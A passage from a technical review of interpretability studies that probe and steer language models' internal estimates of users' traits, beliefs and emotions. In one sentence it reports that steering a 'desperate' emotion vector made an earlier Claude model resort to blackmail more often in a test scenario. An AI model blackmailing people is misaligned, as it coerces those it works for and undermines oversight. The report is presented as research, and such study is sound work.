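Some probes pass this test. Earlier researchers trained probes to read the locations of places from the activations of Llama 2 models. Spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61, since many place names contain clues to their location, but the probes reached 0.88 and 0.91, recovering at least 70% of the headroom above that baseline. Another group trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements translated Spanish words into English, a baseline that only counted words scored 0.49, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97.

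Garg cautions that TalkTuner's published accuracies can't establish whether the model has a user model, because Chen and colleagues had the conversations written to reflect each trait.

### Wording is the only evidence a reader has

A defender of the probes could reply that anyone reading a message has only its wording to go on. A librarian answering letters may realize from the spelling and subject that one is from a child. It would be odd to deny that she has an idea of the writer's age just because a program that counts words could have guessed it too.

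The reply is right that a floor close to the probe's score doesn't count against a user model. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the user than the text does. Garg accepts this and notes that the word counter's inputs hold, in principle, the same information as the whole conversation. The word counter is limited because it has to learn everything from the labeled training conversations. The headroom is what the model adds through knowledge from its own training or through computation. The librarian also has such knowledge, so she could place a letter about losing a milk tooth even if she had never seen another letter about one.

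A useful test of a probe uses messages with cues that a reader with general knowledge would understand but that a word counter couldn't have learned from its training examples. The test on true and false statements had this form. For users, the equivalent is to train a probe on people who state their age and test it on people who mention a pension or a school timetable. Garg says that a real test needs data in which the wording doesn't cue the trait, but taken literally that can't work, because no reader could infer a user's age from a message that gave no indication of it.

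A second kind of data would keep the words similar but change whom they describe. For example, one user might write that her grandmother can't work a new phone, while another writes that she can't work her own new phone and that her granddaughter had to set it up. A probe that detects the user's age should separate these two users, while one that detects any sign of old age in the text would not. Researchers would also need real conversations with people who had reported their own traits. A classifier based on word counts and trained on the same conversations would provide a baseline for the probe's accuracy, and careful human readers would provide a rough upper limit.

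The strongest evidence for a user model, in the sense used here, would come from cases where the probe and the word counter disagree. If the probe classifies a user as a woman, the word counter classifies her as a man, and the model responds as it would to a woman, then the probe has detected something about the model that can't be learned from the wording alone. A probe's accuracy at reading traits may be a poor guide to whether it detects this. The control probes were less accurate than word counting, yet they steered the model's replies more reliably than the reading probes did.

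The TalkTuner data may already leave the probe some room to outperform the word counter. The word counter scores only 0.77 on LLaMa2Chat's gender conversations, so the probe could beat it by up to 0.23 there. The probe's accuracy on those conversations alone would therefore be more informative than the pooled figure of 0.94.

### From stated traits to indirect cues

Ten months before Garg's analysis, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, ran an experiment similar to the first of these tests. They studied four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B from the United States. They trained their probes on 2,500 invented messages in which the user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor). Each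 message also mentions someone with different traits, such as a rich neighbor of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to read only the user's traits. Another 500 messages disclosed none of these traits.

They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, where guessing gives 0.5. On stated traits, the three larger models averaged 0.99 or more and OLMo averaged 0.92. High scores are expected here because the user has just stated the trait in the conversation.

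They then applied the same probes to messages that contained only indirect cues. When users of Magistral gave only a first name, the probe separated names that are mostly male in United States census data from names that are mostly female, with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC was 0.984 for separating surnames more common among Black Americans from surnames more common among White Americans.

Occupations gave a finer test, because each of the 50 has a known share of women. When a user mentioned an occupation with a higher share of women, the probes tended to read the user more strongly as female. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. Class was harder to read. The correlation between the probes' class readings and hourly wages was 0.70 for GPT-OSS but only 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen.

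The researchers also compared the probes with a survey in which 398 Americans rated items such as foods and sports on scales of gender, race and class. For pairs of items that the respondents clearly distinguished, GPT-OSS's activations gave the same order as the respondents about 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class. For the class ratings of clothes, the figure was 51%, barely above chance.

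A word-count classifier trained on "I'm a woman" would have no basis for classifying someone who works as a nanny. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report this baseline's accuracy, but it should be near chance for most of these cues, so the probes' success must come largely from associations that the models learned in training. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could check this directly. Across occupations, the share of women among the workers described in that text had a correlation of 0.80 with OLMo's gender reading.

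The probes may still be detecting a word's associations rather than a conclusion about the user. They were trained to ignore a neighbor's traits when the user states them outright, but in the tests on indirect cues, the name or occupation always belonged to the user. If "my neighbor is a nanny" moved the gender reading as much as "I'm a nanny", the probe would be responding to the word "nanny" regardless of whom it described. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti leave open whether their findings carry over to messages from real users.

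Stated and indirect cues may also lead to different representations, even when one probe responds to both. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained separate probes for explicit mentions of race and ethnicity and for indirect cues such as language or country. The two kinds of probe identified parts of the network that only partly overlapped. The parts identified for explicit mentions corresponded to group labels such as "Asian" or "Black", while the parts identified for indirect cues corresponded to places such as Haiti, Nigeria or Vietnam. A model could therefore connect a user with the Caribbean without representing them as Black in the way it would if they had said so.

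### Changing one thing in a message

Researchers can also test what a probe responds to by changing one feature of a message and measuring how much the probe's reading changes. An informal experiment posted online in 2026 did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and probes modeled on those of Chen and colleagues. The experimenter started from 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel, cooking and money, and made 520 pairs of messages. The messages in each pair differed in one feature, such as an emoji, a slang word or a typing error.

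Emojis shifted the gender reading more than any other kind of edit, including an explicit statement about the user. The average shift was 0.62, measured before σ turns the sum into a probability, compared with 0.035 for random edits. The effect was reliable but not huge. The probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a male user, and a shift of 0.62 would lower that only to about 0.89. Still, adding one emoji changed the classification of 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

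More complex grammar raised the education reading more than any other edit, while typing errors sometimes lowered it. Words such as "five-star" changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect on any trait. The experimenter also trained new probes on three larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found a very similar overall pattern, although the effects varied in size.

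Because everything else in the message stays the same, these pairs can identify what causes the probe's reading to change, which a comparison of whole conversations can't do. But the probe's reading may not reflect the model's own associations. If GPT-3.5 tended to write more emojis for the female users it invented, probes trained on conversations like those of Chen and colleagues would learn to treat emojis as a sign that the user is female, whether or not the model being probed does. That would also explain why the pattern recurs in other models.

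Some readings look more like reactions to words than conclusions about a person. "As a dad of three" scored 0.996 for male, but "as a mum of three" only lowered the score to 0.50, and "my husband and I" scored slightly more male than a neutral message. The experimenter points out that "mum" moved the reading about as far from its strong male default as "dad" did, in the opposite direction, and that the husband result rests on a single phrase. Even so, few human readers would be unsure of the gender of someone who calls herself a mum.

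In the one check against the model's behavior, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding an emoji shifted the probe's reading to female and the reply toward anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the activations back toward male, the reassuring tone disappeared. This kind of evidence could show that the model uses what the probe reads, but it is a single example.

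### Probes on real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to providing the real data needed to settle the dispute over wording. It uses two collections of conversations between chat models and people who had reported their own traits. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other collection has 26,521 conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to predict traits such as age, gender, education and religion.

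The results were far below those for invented users. The researchers measured them by macro F1, which gives every group equal weight, so a probe can't score well by always predicting the largest one. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 when the probes classified users into all the groups, and around 70 when they classified them into two groups of equal size. Except for Gemma and education on PRISM, this was still better than guessing or always predicting the largest group, at least in some of the later layers. English proficiency was the easiest trait to read, which would make sense if the probes depended heavily on wording.

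Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did little better when the researchers asked it directly about the PRISM users' traits. It beat always guessing the largest group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. It labeled too many users as male, as young, and as native English speakers.

These scores may be low because the models form only a faint representation of who is writing, or because the conversations don't contain enough information for even a perfect reader to do well. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, may give no sign of their religion or education. The best possible score on real conversations may therefore be only slightly above the baseline. Invented conversations also leave little room for improvement, because their baseline is already so high.

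Neplenbroek and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing and with always guessing the largest group, but not with a classifier based on word counts or with human readers, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers also don't show that the probes rely on anything more than the topic of the conversation. In PRISM, for example, younger users were more likely to talk about looking for a job, so recognizing that topic would help a probe predict a user's age.

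## Probing studies: reading a user's beliefs, aims and feelings

Evidence that models represent a user's beliefs and feelings matters more here than evidence on traits such as age, because a reply can change beliefs and feelings but not those traits. Evidence on beliefs and feelings is also harder to get, since a belief may change mid-conversation and nobody can check afterwards what it was. Researchers have mostly started with invented characters, because the story determines what each character believes.

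### Characters with false beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether someone understands that another person can be wrong. In one such story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The reader has to work out what Noor thinks is in the pitcher. If she missed the swap, the right answer is oat milk.

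In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, stories of this kind, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained probes on the activations of attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some were trained to predict whether the statement was true, and others whether the main character believed it. Probes on many heads succeeded at the first task. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

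Word counting should be much less useful here than in the TalkTuner conversations, because neither "does not see" nor "almond" determines the answer alone. If Noor sees the swap, she believes the almond statement and rejects the oat one. If she misses it, the reverse is true. A classifier that gives each word a separate weight can't represent this rule, so Garg's floor should be close to 50%. A cruder shortcut is still possible, reversing the truth whenever the text says that someone did not see something. It would work well without any general grasp of belief because the stories follow a common template.

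Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the activations affect the model's answers. Without steering, Mistral answered correctly for 95% of the characters who saw the change but only 33% of those who missed it. Neither steering toward "the character believes this" nor steering in a random direction improved accuracy for the characters who missed it. Steering toward "the character believes this and it is false" raised that accuracy to 66%, but lowered accuracy for the characters who saw the change to 85%. So the model can use this information, although it used it badly by default. In the same comparison, GPT-4 got both versions of a story right 97% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 53%, so frequent failure wasn't limited to small models.

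*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Even on the smallest model, probes were 95% accurate on whether the statement was true. They were less accurate on the character's belief, and the results varied by model. Accuracy reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised accuracy by up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B but made almost no difference for the 70B version.

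Larger models have more activations, so a probe is more likely to find a coincidental pattern in them. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, which left nothing real to learn, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. They also compressed the activations to a much smaller set of numbers, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. These controls show that the probes weren't memorizing noise. They are less informative about whether the probes relied on a shortcut, such as a telltale phrase, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the phrase as well as to the belief.

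The readings of the character's belief were also fragile. Putting ten random tokens in front of the statement or adding a statement from an unrelated story lowered their accuracy. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story generally lowered it too, although this should have helped. Only stating the character's initial belief improved it. Accuracy for what was true stayed at around 95%, even with the misleading statement. In a real conversation, a user's beliefs usually come mixed with a lot of unrelated text, so this fragility would matter.

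Bortoletto and colleagues still improved the models' answers by steering with one vector per layer, computed from the average difference between right and wrong answers. With steering, Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions of a story right 91% of the time, up from 47%. With the same vectors, its score on inferring a character's belief from the character's actions rose from 31% to 87%.

Models that do well on these stories may still do poorly on other tasks. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models older than GPT-5 failed every task when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, despite their reported human-level scores on classic false-belief tasks. With written reasoning, models did well at tracking what others knew. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) found that most leading models were close to random at tracking what story characters knew,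 and that extra reasoning gave no clear advantage. The tasks differ, and both papers date from early 2026, so neither settles what current models can do. But if some models track beliefs mainly by writing them down, a probe at a single token could miss the tracking, though it might be visible in the written reasoning.

### A user's beliefs over several turns

Noor is a character the model reads about, whereas Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, studied the beliefs of the user. This personal blog post covers one small model, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B.

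Kamdar collected 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad or the Great Wall is visible from space. In 1,452 conversations, GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, disbelieved it or were unsure, and who were supposed to show this without saying it outright. After the opening message, the user talked about something else for three to six turns, then returned to the topic with a neutral question. At the last token of that question, a probe identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time on claims outside its training set. Guessing would score about 33%, and a classifier based on word counts scored 57.9%.

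Kamdar takes the gap between the probe and the classifier as a sign that the probe detects more than wording. This is doubtful, because the same kind of classifier scored 86.4% immediately after the opening message. That message therefore reveals the belief, and the later drop to 57.9% may just reflect the off-topic text that followed. The more interesting result is that the model's activations still contain information about the user's belief several turns later, while the user is asking something neutral.

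To find out how the user's belief reaches the last token, Kamdar blocked that token from drawing directly on the opening message in every layer, then retrained the probes. Accuracy for the user's belief fell to 38–40%, while a separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. The tokens in between could still draw on the opening message, so if they had stored an easily readable summary of the user's belief, the last token could have used it. The model therefore seems to look up the belief when it is needed. Kamdar compares this with *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which identified a similar retrieval process for characters in false-belief stories.

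Looking things up isn't necessarily a weakness. A doctor who rereads her notes before each appointment can still know what a patient believes, unless he has changed his mind since she wrote them. The users in Kamdar's study never changed their minds, and Kamdar leaves the case of a user who accepts the assistant's explanation to future work.

Kamdar also tried to steer the model between "the user believes this" and "the user disbelieves this", but the tone and length of its answers didn't change reliably. The directions for different claims had little in common, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A model of this size may have no general direction for a user's belief. Another kind of intervention mostly produced garbled text because of a bug Kamdar had not found. The information the probe detects doesn't count as part of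 a user model, in the sense used here, until someone shows that it affects the replies.

### When someone else takes over the keyboard

Another informal experiment, posted online by a single researcher, tested how quickly a model revises its estimate of a user's age. It used Llama-3.2-3B, which is even smaller than Kamdar's model, and a probe trained on Chen and colleagues' age conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test conversations, four for each of the 12 possible switches between age groups. In each conversation, the first two user messages fit one group and the last three fit another. Sometimes the user announced the change, such as a child saying their mother was taking over, and sometimes the new person started typing without any announcement.

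The probe registered an announced switch almost immediately and an unannounced one within about two turns on average, so the estimate doesn't stay fixed at the first impression. However, a probe that relied on wording would behave the same way, because a memo about project deadlines shares few words with a question about a teddy bear. When the researcher asked the model directly for the user's age group, it mostly answered "child", regardless of who was writing.

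Even a perfect result here would fall short of tracking a mental state, since the estimate changed because a different person was writing. To aim at a user's belief, a model would have to revise its estimate of the same person, sometimes in response to its own messages.

### From traits and earlier opinions to beliefs

A model that can't read a user's beliefs directly might still guess them from the kind of person the user seems to be. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works, using records of 5,775 people who took sides in debates on the website Debate.org between 2007 and 2018. Nine open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, predicted whether each person would agree with a further claim. The models received no information about the person, the person's demographics, their earlier stances, or both. The table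 gives the average macro F1 out of 100, where guessing scores about 50.

| Information about the person | All topics | Religion | Politics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 46.4 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 52.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 51.8 |

Demographics helped most with religion and politics, where opinions correlate with social identity. For sports, the person's earlier stances were more useful. The best single model, Phi 4, scored 63.5 when given both demographics and earlier stances. Performance mostly declined when a model received more than 50 earlier stances.

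These figures probably overstate how well traits predict beliefs. The demographics included the person's declared political and religious ideology, so for a claim about God the models already had something close to the answer. The models were also given the traits, which they would have to infer in a conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that probes inferred traits poorly with real users. A model that has to guess a trait and then guess a belief from it will often be wrong about the individual, even if it is right about the group.

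Malone and colleagues had no human predictors for comparison, and some of the errors may come from people whose recorded votes were inconsistent. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) compares earlier models, including GPT-4, with humans on data from the same website. The models did about as well as humans at predicting which stance people held before and after reading a debate. Predicting the later stance is close to effect prediction, but far from planning to change a belief. If most readers kept their original opinion, a model could have done well by giving the same prediction twice.

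### Whose emotion is it?

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied representations of emotions in a much more capable model, the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. After some filtering, this gave them an emotion vector for each word, which they could use as a probe and for steering.

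The dispute about wording applies here too. The researchers told the model not to name the emotion in its stories, but a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest still conveys desperation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated this kind of test with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors was enough to identify emotions, including on new topics and in texts that never named them. The original study's stories weren't available, so this tests the method, not Claude itself. Still, it means that success on such stories alone is weak evidence that a model represents an emotion in any deeper sense.

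Other results from Sofroniew and colleagues are harder to explain by word averages, because the researchers kept the text almost constant. In one test, a user writes that they took some Tylenol, feel great, no longer have pain and would like help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers. The model had apparently combined the dose with the rest of the message and represented the danger.

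The same test shows that these vectors are easy to misread. The user feels great at either dose, so a monitor that treated the reading as the user's emotion would report terror in someone who is happy. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation, and describe the vectors more generally as tracking whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point.

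To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They compared the vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply and found a correlation of only 0.11. The vectors just before the reply also predicted its tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the message (0.59). So the model wasn't simply copying the user's mood into its answer.

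They then set the two speakers' emotions independently in invented dialogues, for example pairing an excited human with a melancholy assistant, so they could train separate probes for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The direction for the human's emotion while the human was talking was very similar to the direction for the assistant's emotion while the assistant was talking. Both were nearly at right angles to the directions for the listener's emotion. The same pattern appeared when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2".

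Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore represents the user's emotion separately from the assistant's, but it separates them by who is speaking, not by who is the user. While the model writes a reply, the "other speaker" directions represent the user's emotion. Those directions also seem to include something of how the current speaker might react, so they aren't a clean measure of what the user feels. The researchers suggest that including this reaction could help regulate the emotional course of a conversation.

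Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion, readable even when the emotion had no bearing on the current words. They trained a new probe for 15 emotions, which scored 76% when speakers hid their feelings and 39% when they talked about a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. But when the researchers applied it to ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings showed little emotion, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting record exists, the model may store it in a more complicated form or retrieve it when needed. The second possibility resembles what Kamdar found for beliefs.

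Some evidence suggests that a user's emotion remains readable during the reply. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained a probe on two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, to recover the emotion of the user's message from successive points in the model's answer. The signal faded over several hundred tokens, with anger and fear lasting longest. But a reply to a frightened person tends to be soothing throughout, so the probe may have identified the user's emotion from the assistant's tone.

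Steering gives stronger evidence of influence. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" vector, an earlier version of the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test scenario. But their original emotion vectors match the current speaker's emotion more closely than the other speaker's, so this result mostly concerns the emotion represented for the assistant. A corresponding test for the user's emotion would strengthen the "other speaker" direction for fear while the model replies to a calm message, and check whether the model starts to offer reassurance.

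### A running estimate of one user

None of these studies shows that a frontier model keeps a running estimate of what one user believes and revises it after its own replies. Kamdar's study comes closest in subject, but it used a small model and users who never changed their minds. Sofroniew and colleagues used a model that was then at the frontier, but they studied emotions, not beliefs, and found no lasting record of them. The user's aims have received the least attention. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest applying their methods to desires and intentions, and Holmov and colleagues include the user's inferred mood and truth-seeking among the attributes they extract. Wang and colleagues cite evaluations in which assistants failed to understand or act on simulated users' unstated intentions.

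Several recent datasets include mental states that change. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) has 5,794 questions about dialogues in which a speaker's mental state changes at a known turn. The questions cover what the speaker believed before the change, what they believed after it, and when it happened. The model answers as an outside reader, though, not as one of the speakers.

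Simulated users could fill that gap. In *KnowSim* (2026), a simulated user talks to an assistant, and the program records which points the user understands. A good explanation raises the user's understanding of a point by one step, unless too many unfamiliar points at once overload the user. Wang and colleagues' Mind2Dialogue keeps a similar record of beliefs and moods. It hides this record from the model in training, but researchers could use it as the correct answer for a probe at every turn. Wang and colleagues stress that these records are variables in a simulation, not measurements of a real person's mind, so a probe that succeeds on them would still need testing with real people.

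The timing of changes in such a probe's estimate would matter. Suppose a user believes that honey goes bad, and the model explains why it doesn't. If the estimate changes only after the user writes "oh, I never knew that", the model has inferred the change from the user's reply. If it changes at the end of the model's explanation, before the user replies, the model may have predicted the explanation's effect. Researchers could then repeat the conversation with a user who has said that no chatbot will ever change her mind about honey. A model that predicts effects should predict little change in her belief. If the estimate changes just as much for her, the probe is probably responding to the correction in the text.

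## Controlled comparisons: changing the user and watching the reply

A probe can find information about a user that does not affect the model's answer. To test whether the model uses such information, researchers keep the request the same, change who seems to be asking, and compare the replies. They can make the change in the prompt, for example by replacing a man's name with a woman's, or inside the model, by steering the activations that represent the user.

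A cue about the user, such as "I'm a student", can affect the reply in two ways:

cue → user model → reply

cue → reply

In the direct path, the word "student" may bring up student discounts simply because those words often occur together. Changing the cue measures the total effect of both paths. Steering changes the activations but not the words, so any difference in the reply must come from the change in activations. But researchers choose the size of that change, and it may be larger than any real message would produce.

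Combining the two designs can separate the paths. In an invented example, a model suggests hotels at $200 a night on average, but at $120 when the user mentions being a student, a drop of $80. Researchers could leave the word "student" in the message and steer the user model back to its state without that cue. If the average price then rises to $180, the user model accounts for $60 of the drop and other paths account for $20. The studies below mostly measure one link at a time.

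### Editing the user inside the model

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the activations, so pushing the activations along the direction for age should make the model treat the user as older. Chen and colleagues steered LLaMa2Chat-13B this way with their control probes, using 30 questions for each of the four traits. GPT-4 judged the replies and rated the steering successful in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the trait.

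In one example, the user wants to travel to Hawaii. The model's answer includes direct flights, but leaves them out when the researchers set the user's income to low. The user might welcome cheaper suggestions, but the available flights don't depend on her income, and she can turn down a direct flight herself if she can't afford it. This adaptation looks hard to defend by the rule of thumb about what a fully informed user would endorse.

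These success rates show that the direction can change the replies, but not how much it matters in a normal conversation. In a follow-up study, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) edited the user model in several open models and collected replies to 120 requests. They report that the edits had the same effects as stating the user's trait in the prompt, so the steering apparently didn't produce behavior that no real user would see. When they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested gradually more expensive items.

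They also examined the first link, from the cue to the user model, by deleting single words from a message and measuring how much the probe's reading changed. Together, these results make it likely, but don't prove, that cues work at least partly through the user model. A stated trait and an edit could still produce similar replies by separate paths. In the hotel example, the word "student" and a push toward "low income" might each lower the price even if the word had no effect on the represented income.

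### Reading and changing revealed beliefs

Researchers usually train probes on who the user really is. Choi and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce, instead wanted to read what the model assumes about the user, so they first had to determine those assumptions from its behavior.

The researchers add a follow-up question whose answer depends on the trait, such as where to renew a driver's license, and have the model answer it more than once. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the trait each answer implies. An answer that names an office in Tokyo implies that the user lives in Japan. The average of these judgments is the revealed belief. Some assumptions are only defaults. For example, the model tends to assume that users are American. The researchers therefore kept a training example only if the information about the user made the correct value more likely.

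They then apply two criteria to any method of reading the user model:

- Consistency is how often the reading matches the revealed belief.
- Control is how often the revealed belief changes to a new value when researchers edit the activations so that the reading changes to that value.

Their own method uses a decoder, a second language model that takes in the first model's activations and answers questions about them in plain English. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this technique in *LatentQA*. Someone can ask the decoder what nationality the first model assumes the user has, then ask about religion, without training a new probe.

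Choi and colleagues trained their decoder on invented examples in which a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, reveals something about the user. In one example, the user exercises a few times a month, according to the system prompt, and asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's question. The question doesn't mention exercise, so the decoder can succeed only if that information has reached those activations.

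The researchers tested the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B on real conversations from PRISM. It identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender. The decoder therefore seems to pick up some of the model's mistakes as well as its correct guesses, as a good reading of a user model should.

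The 73% comes from a favorable selection of conversations. Many of the follow-up requests the researchers tried were biased. For example, when the user asked for a story about themselves, Llama almost always made the main character a woman. Only two requests worked well, one for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for an imaginary obituary, and the researchers kept a conversation only if both gave the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the other traits or for the larger 70B model. An obituary is also very different from ordinary advice, so a gender that shows up there might not affect a reply about credit card debt.

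Asking directly worked much worse with the larger model. On PRISM, the 70B model named the user's gender correctly 26% of the time in free text and 6% in a multiple-choice format, while its decoder was correct 47% of the time. Although 47% is still a poor score, the gap suggests that asking can miss part of what a model has inferred when the model declines to guess.

### Why one layer was enough for reading but not for steering

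To steer with the decoder, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give a target answer such as "male". They compared a decoder that read one middle layer with one that read every layer. Both could read traits, and neither was clearly better at it. Steering with the middle-layer decoder switched the decoder's answer to the new value but changed the model's behavior much less. Steering through all the layers changed both the decoder's answer and the model's behavior.

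One possible reason is that editing a middle layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Later tokens can still use the original information in those layers, so the model can recover some of what the edit was supposed to replace. Another possibility is that the 20 steps changed the decoder's answer without changing whatever the model itself relies on.

A further experiment suggests that such misses happen. The researchers trained a decoder on the keys and values, the parts of each layer's computation through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. Editing these in every layer should leave none of the old information available, yet steering with this decoder worked no better than with the middle-layer one. A decoder seems able to be right about the user for reasons largely unrelated to how the model uses the information.

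The training data also mattered. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general examples identified traits about as well in many of the tests and almost perfectly on one set of self-descriptions, but it was clearly worse at steering on that set.

Choi and colleagues also tested the decoder against edits to the model that were made without using the decoder. They traced which neurons, small units within each layer, contributed most to the model's answer about a user's country, and found sets of 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In these tests, users hinted at their country, for example by saying they couldn't start the day without kimchi stew, and then asked for an infobox. Strengthening the neurons for France made the model more likely to write "France", and the decoder's reading matched this change reasonably closely, although its training had included no such edits.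 This is good evidence that the decoder tracks something the model uses, at least for a user's country.

### Belief self-distillation

Holmov and colleagues combine reading and steering in a single method, belief self-distillation. Distillation normally means training one model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. Here both are copies of the same language model, and neither changes during training. The difference is in what they receive. The teacher reads a conversation. The student gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high, together with a short vector computed from the teacher's activations:

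v = A h

h̃ = h_S + B v

In the first line, h contains the teacher's activations in one layer at the last token of the conversation. A compresses h into v, which has 128 numbers, 1/32 as many as h. The second line uses B to expand v to full length and adds the result to the student's activations, h_S.

Training adjusts only A and B. It aims to make the student's answers match those that the model gives when it has read the whole conversation. If b is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the options after reading the conversation, and b̂ is the student's list, then the loss is the average over conversations and questions of

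D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b log(b / b̂)

The sum runs over the options, and it is zero when the two lists are the same. Suppose the model, given the conversation, outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for low, middle and high income. A student that outputs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.59, while one that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of about 0.03. The student is not given the conversation, so it can improve only if v carries information about this user.

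The researchers did this for 13 attributes of the user, mostly traits or general attitudes such as continent, education and trust in AI.

To steer the model, they take the difference between the average v for two groups, such as users the model takes to be men or women, and add it to the activations through B. They measured how often this changed the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, over 86 pairs of values with 50 test items each. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering flipped 78% of the answers. The same kind of difference computed from raw activations flipped 21%, and random vectors of equal length flipped 13%. The advantage over raw activations was smaller in two other models, at 23 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B and 13 for Qwen3-8B. Random vectors flipped more answers in Qwen than in Llama, at 27%.

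The edits were not very precise. They flipped 78% of the answers about the intended attribute, but also 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. Some of these extra changes may reflect real associations, since a model that infers a user is poorer might reasonably lower its estimate of their education. But if a reply changes after an edit to income, the cause may be another attribute that the edit also changed.

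The 78% is also limited as evidence because B was trained to change answers to this same kind of multiple-choice question. It shows that the method can change what the model answers when asked about the user, but it is weaker evidence that the changed information affects ordinary replies. Holmov and colleagues give examples of changes in ordinary replies, such as a different film recommendation and a story whose protagonist changes gender, while the 120 requests in Chen and colleagues' follow-up provide a broader test. Holmov and colleagues also find that what a model infers about a user's intentions affects how readily it refuses a request.

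### Stated traits and inferred traits

The same study gives a reason for caution about experiments that simply tell the model who the user is. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue about the user, followed by an unrelated task. They trained another set on natural conversations, using the model's own multiple-choice answers as labels. They then tested both sets on both kinds of text. The scores are macro F1, where 1 is perfect:

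| Model | Trained on explicit cues, tested on explicit cues | Trained on explicit cues, tested on natural conversations | Trained on natural conversations, tested on explicit cues | Trained on natural conversations, tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

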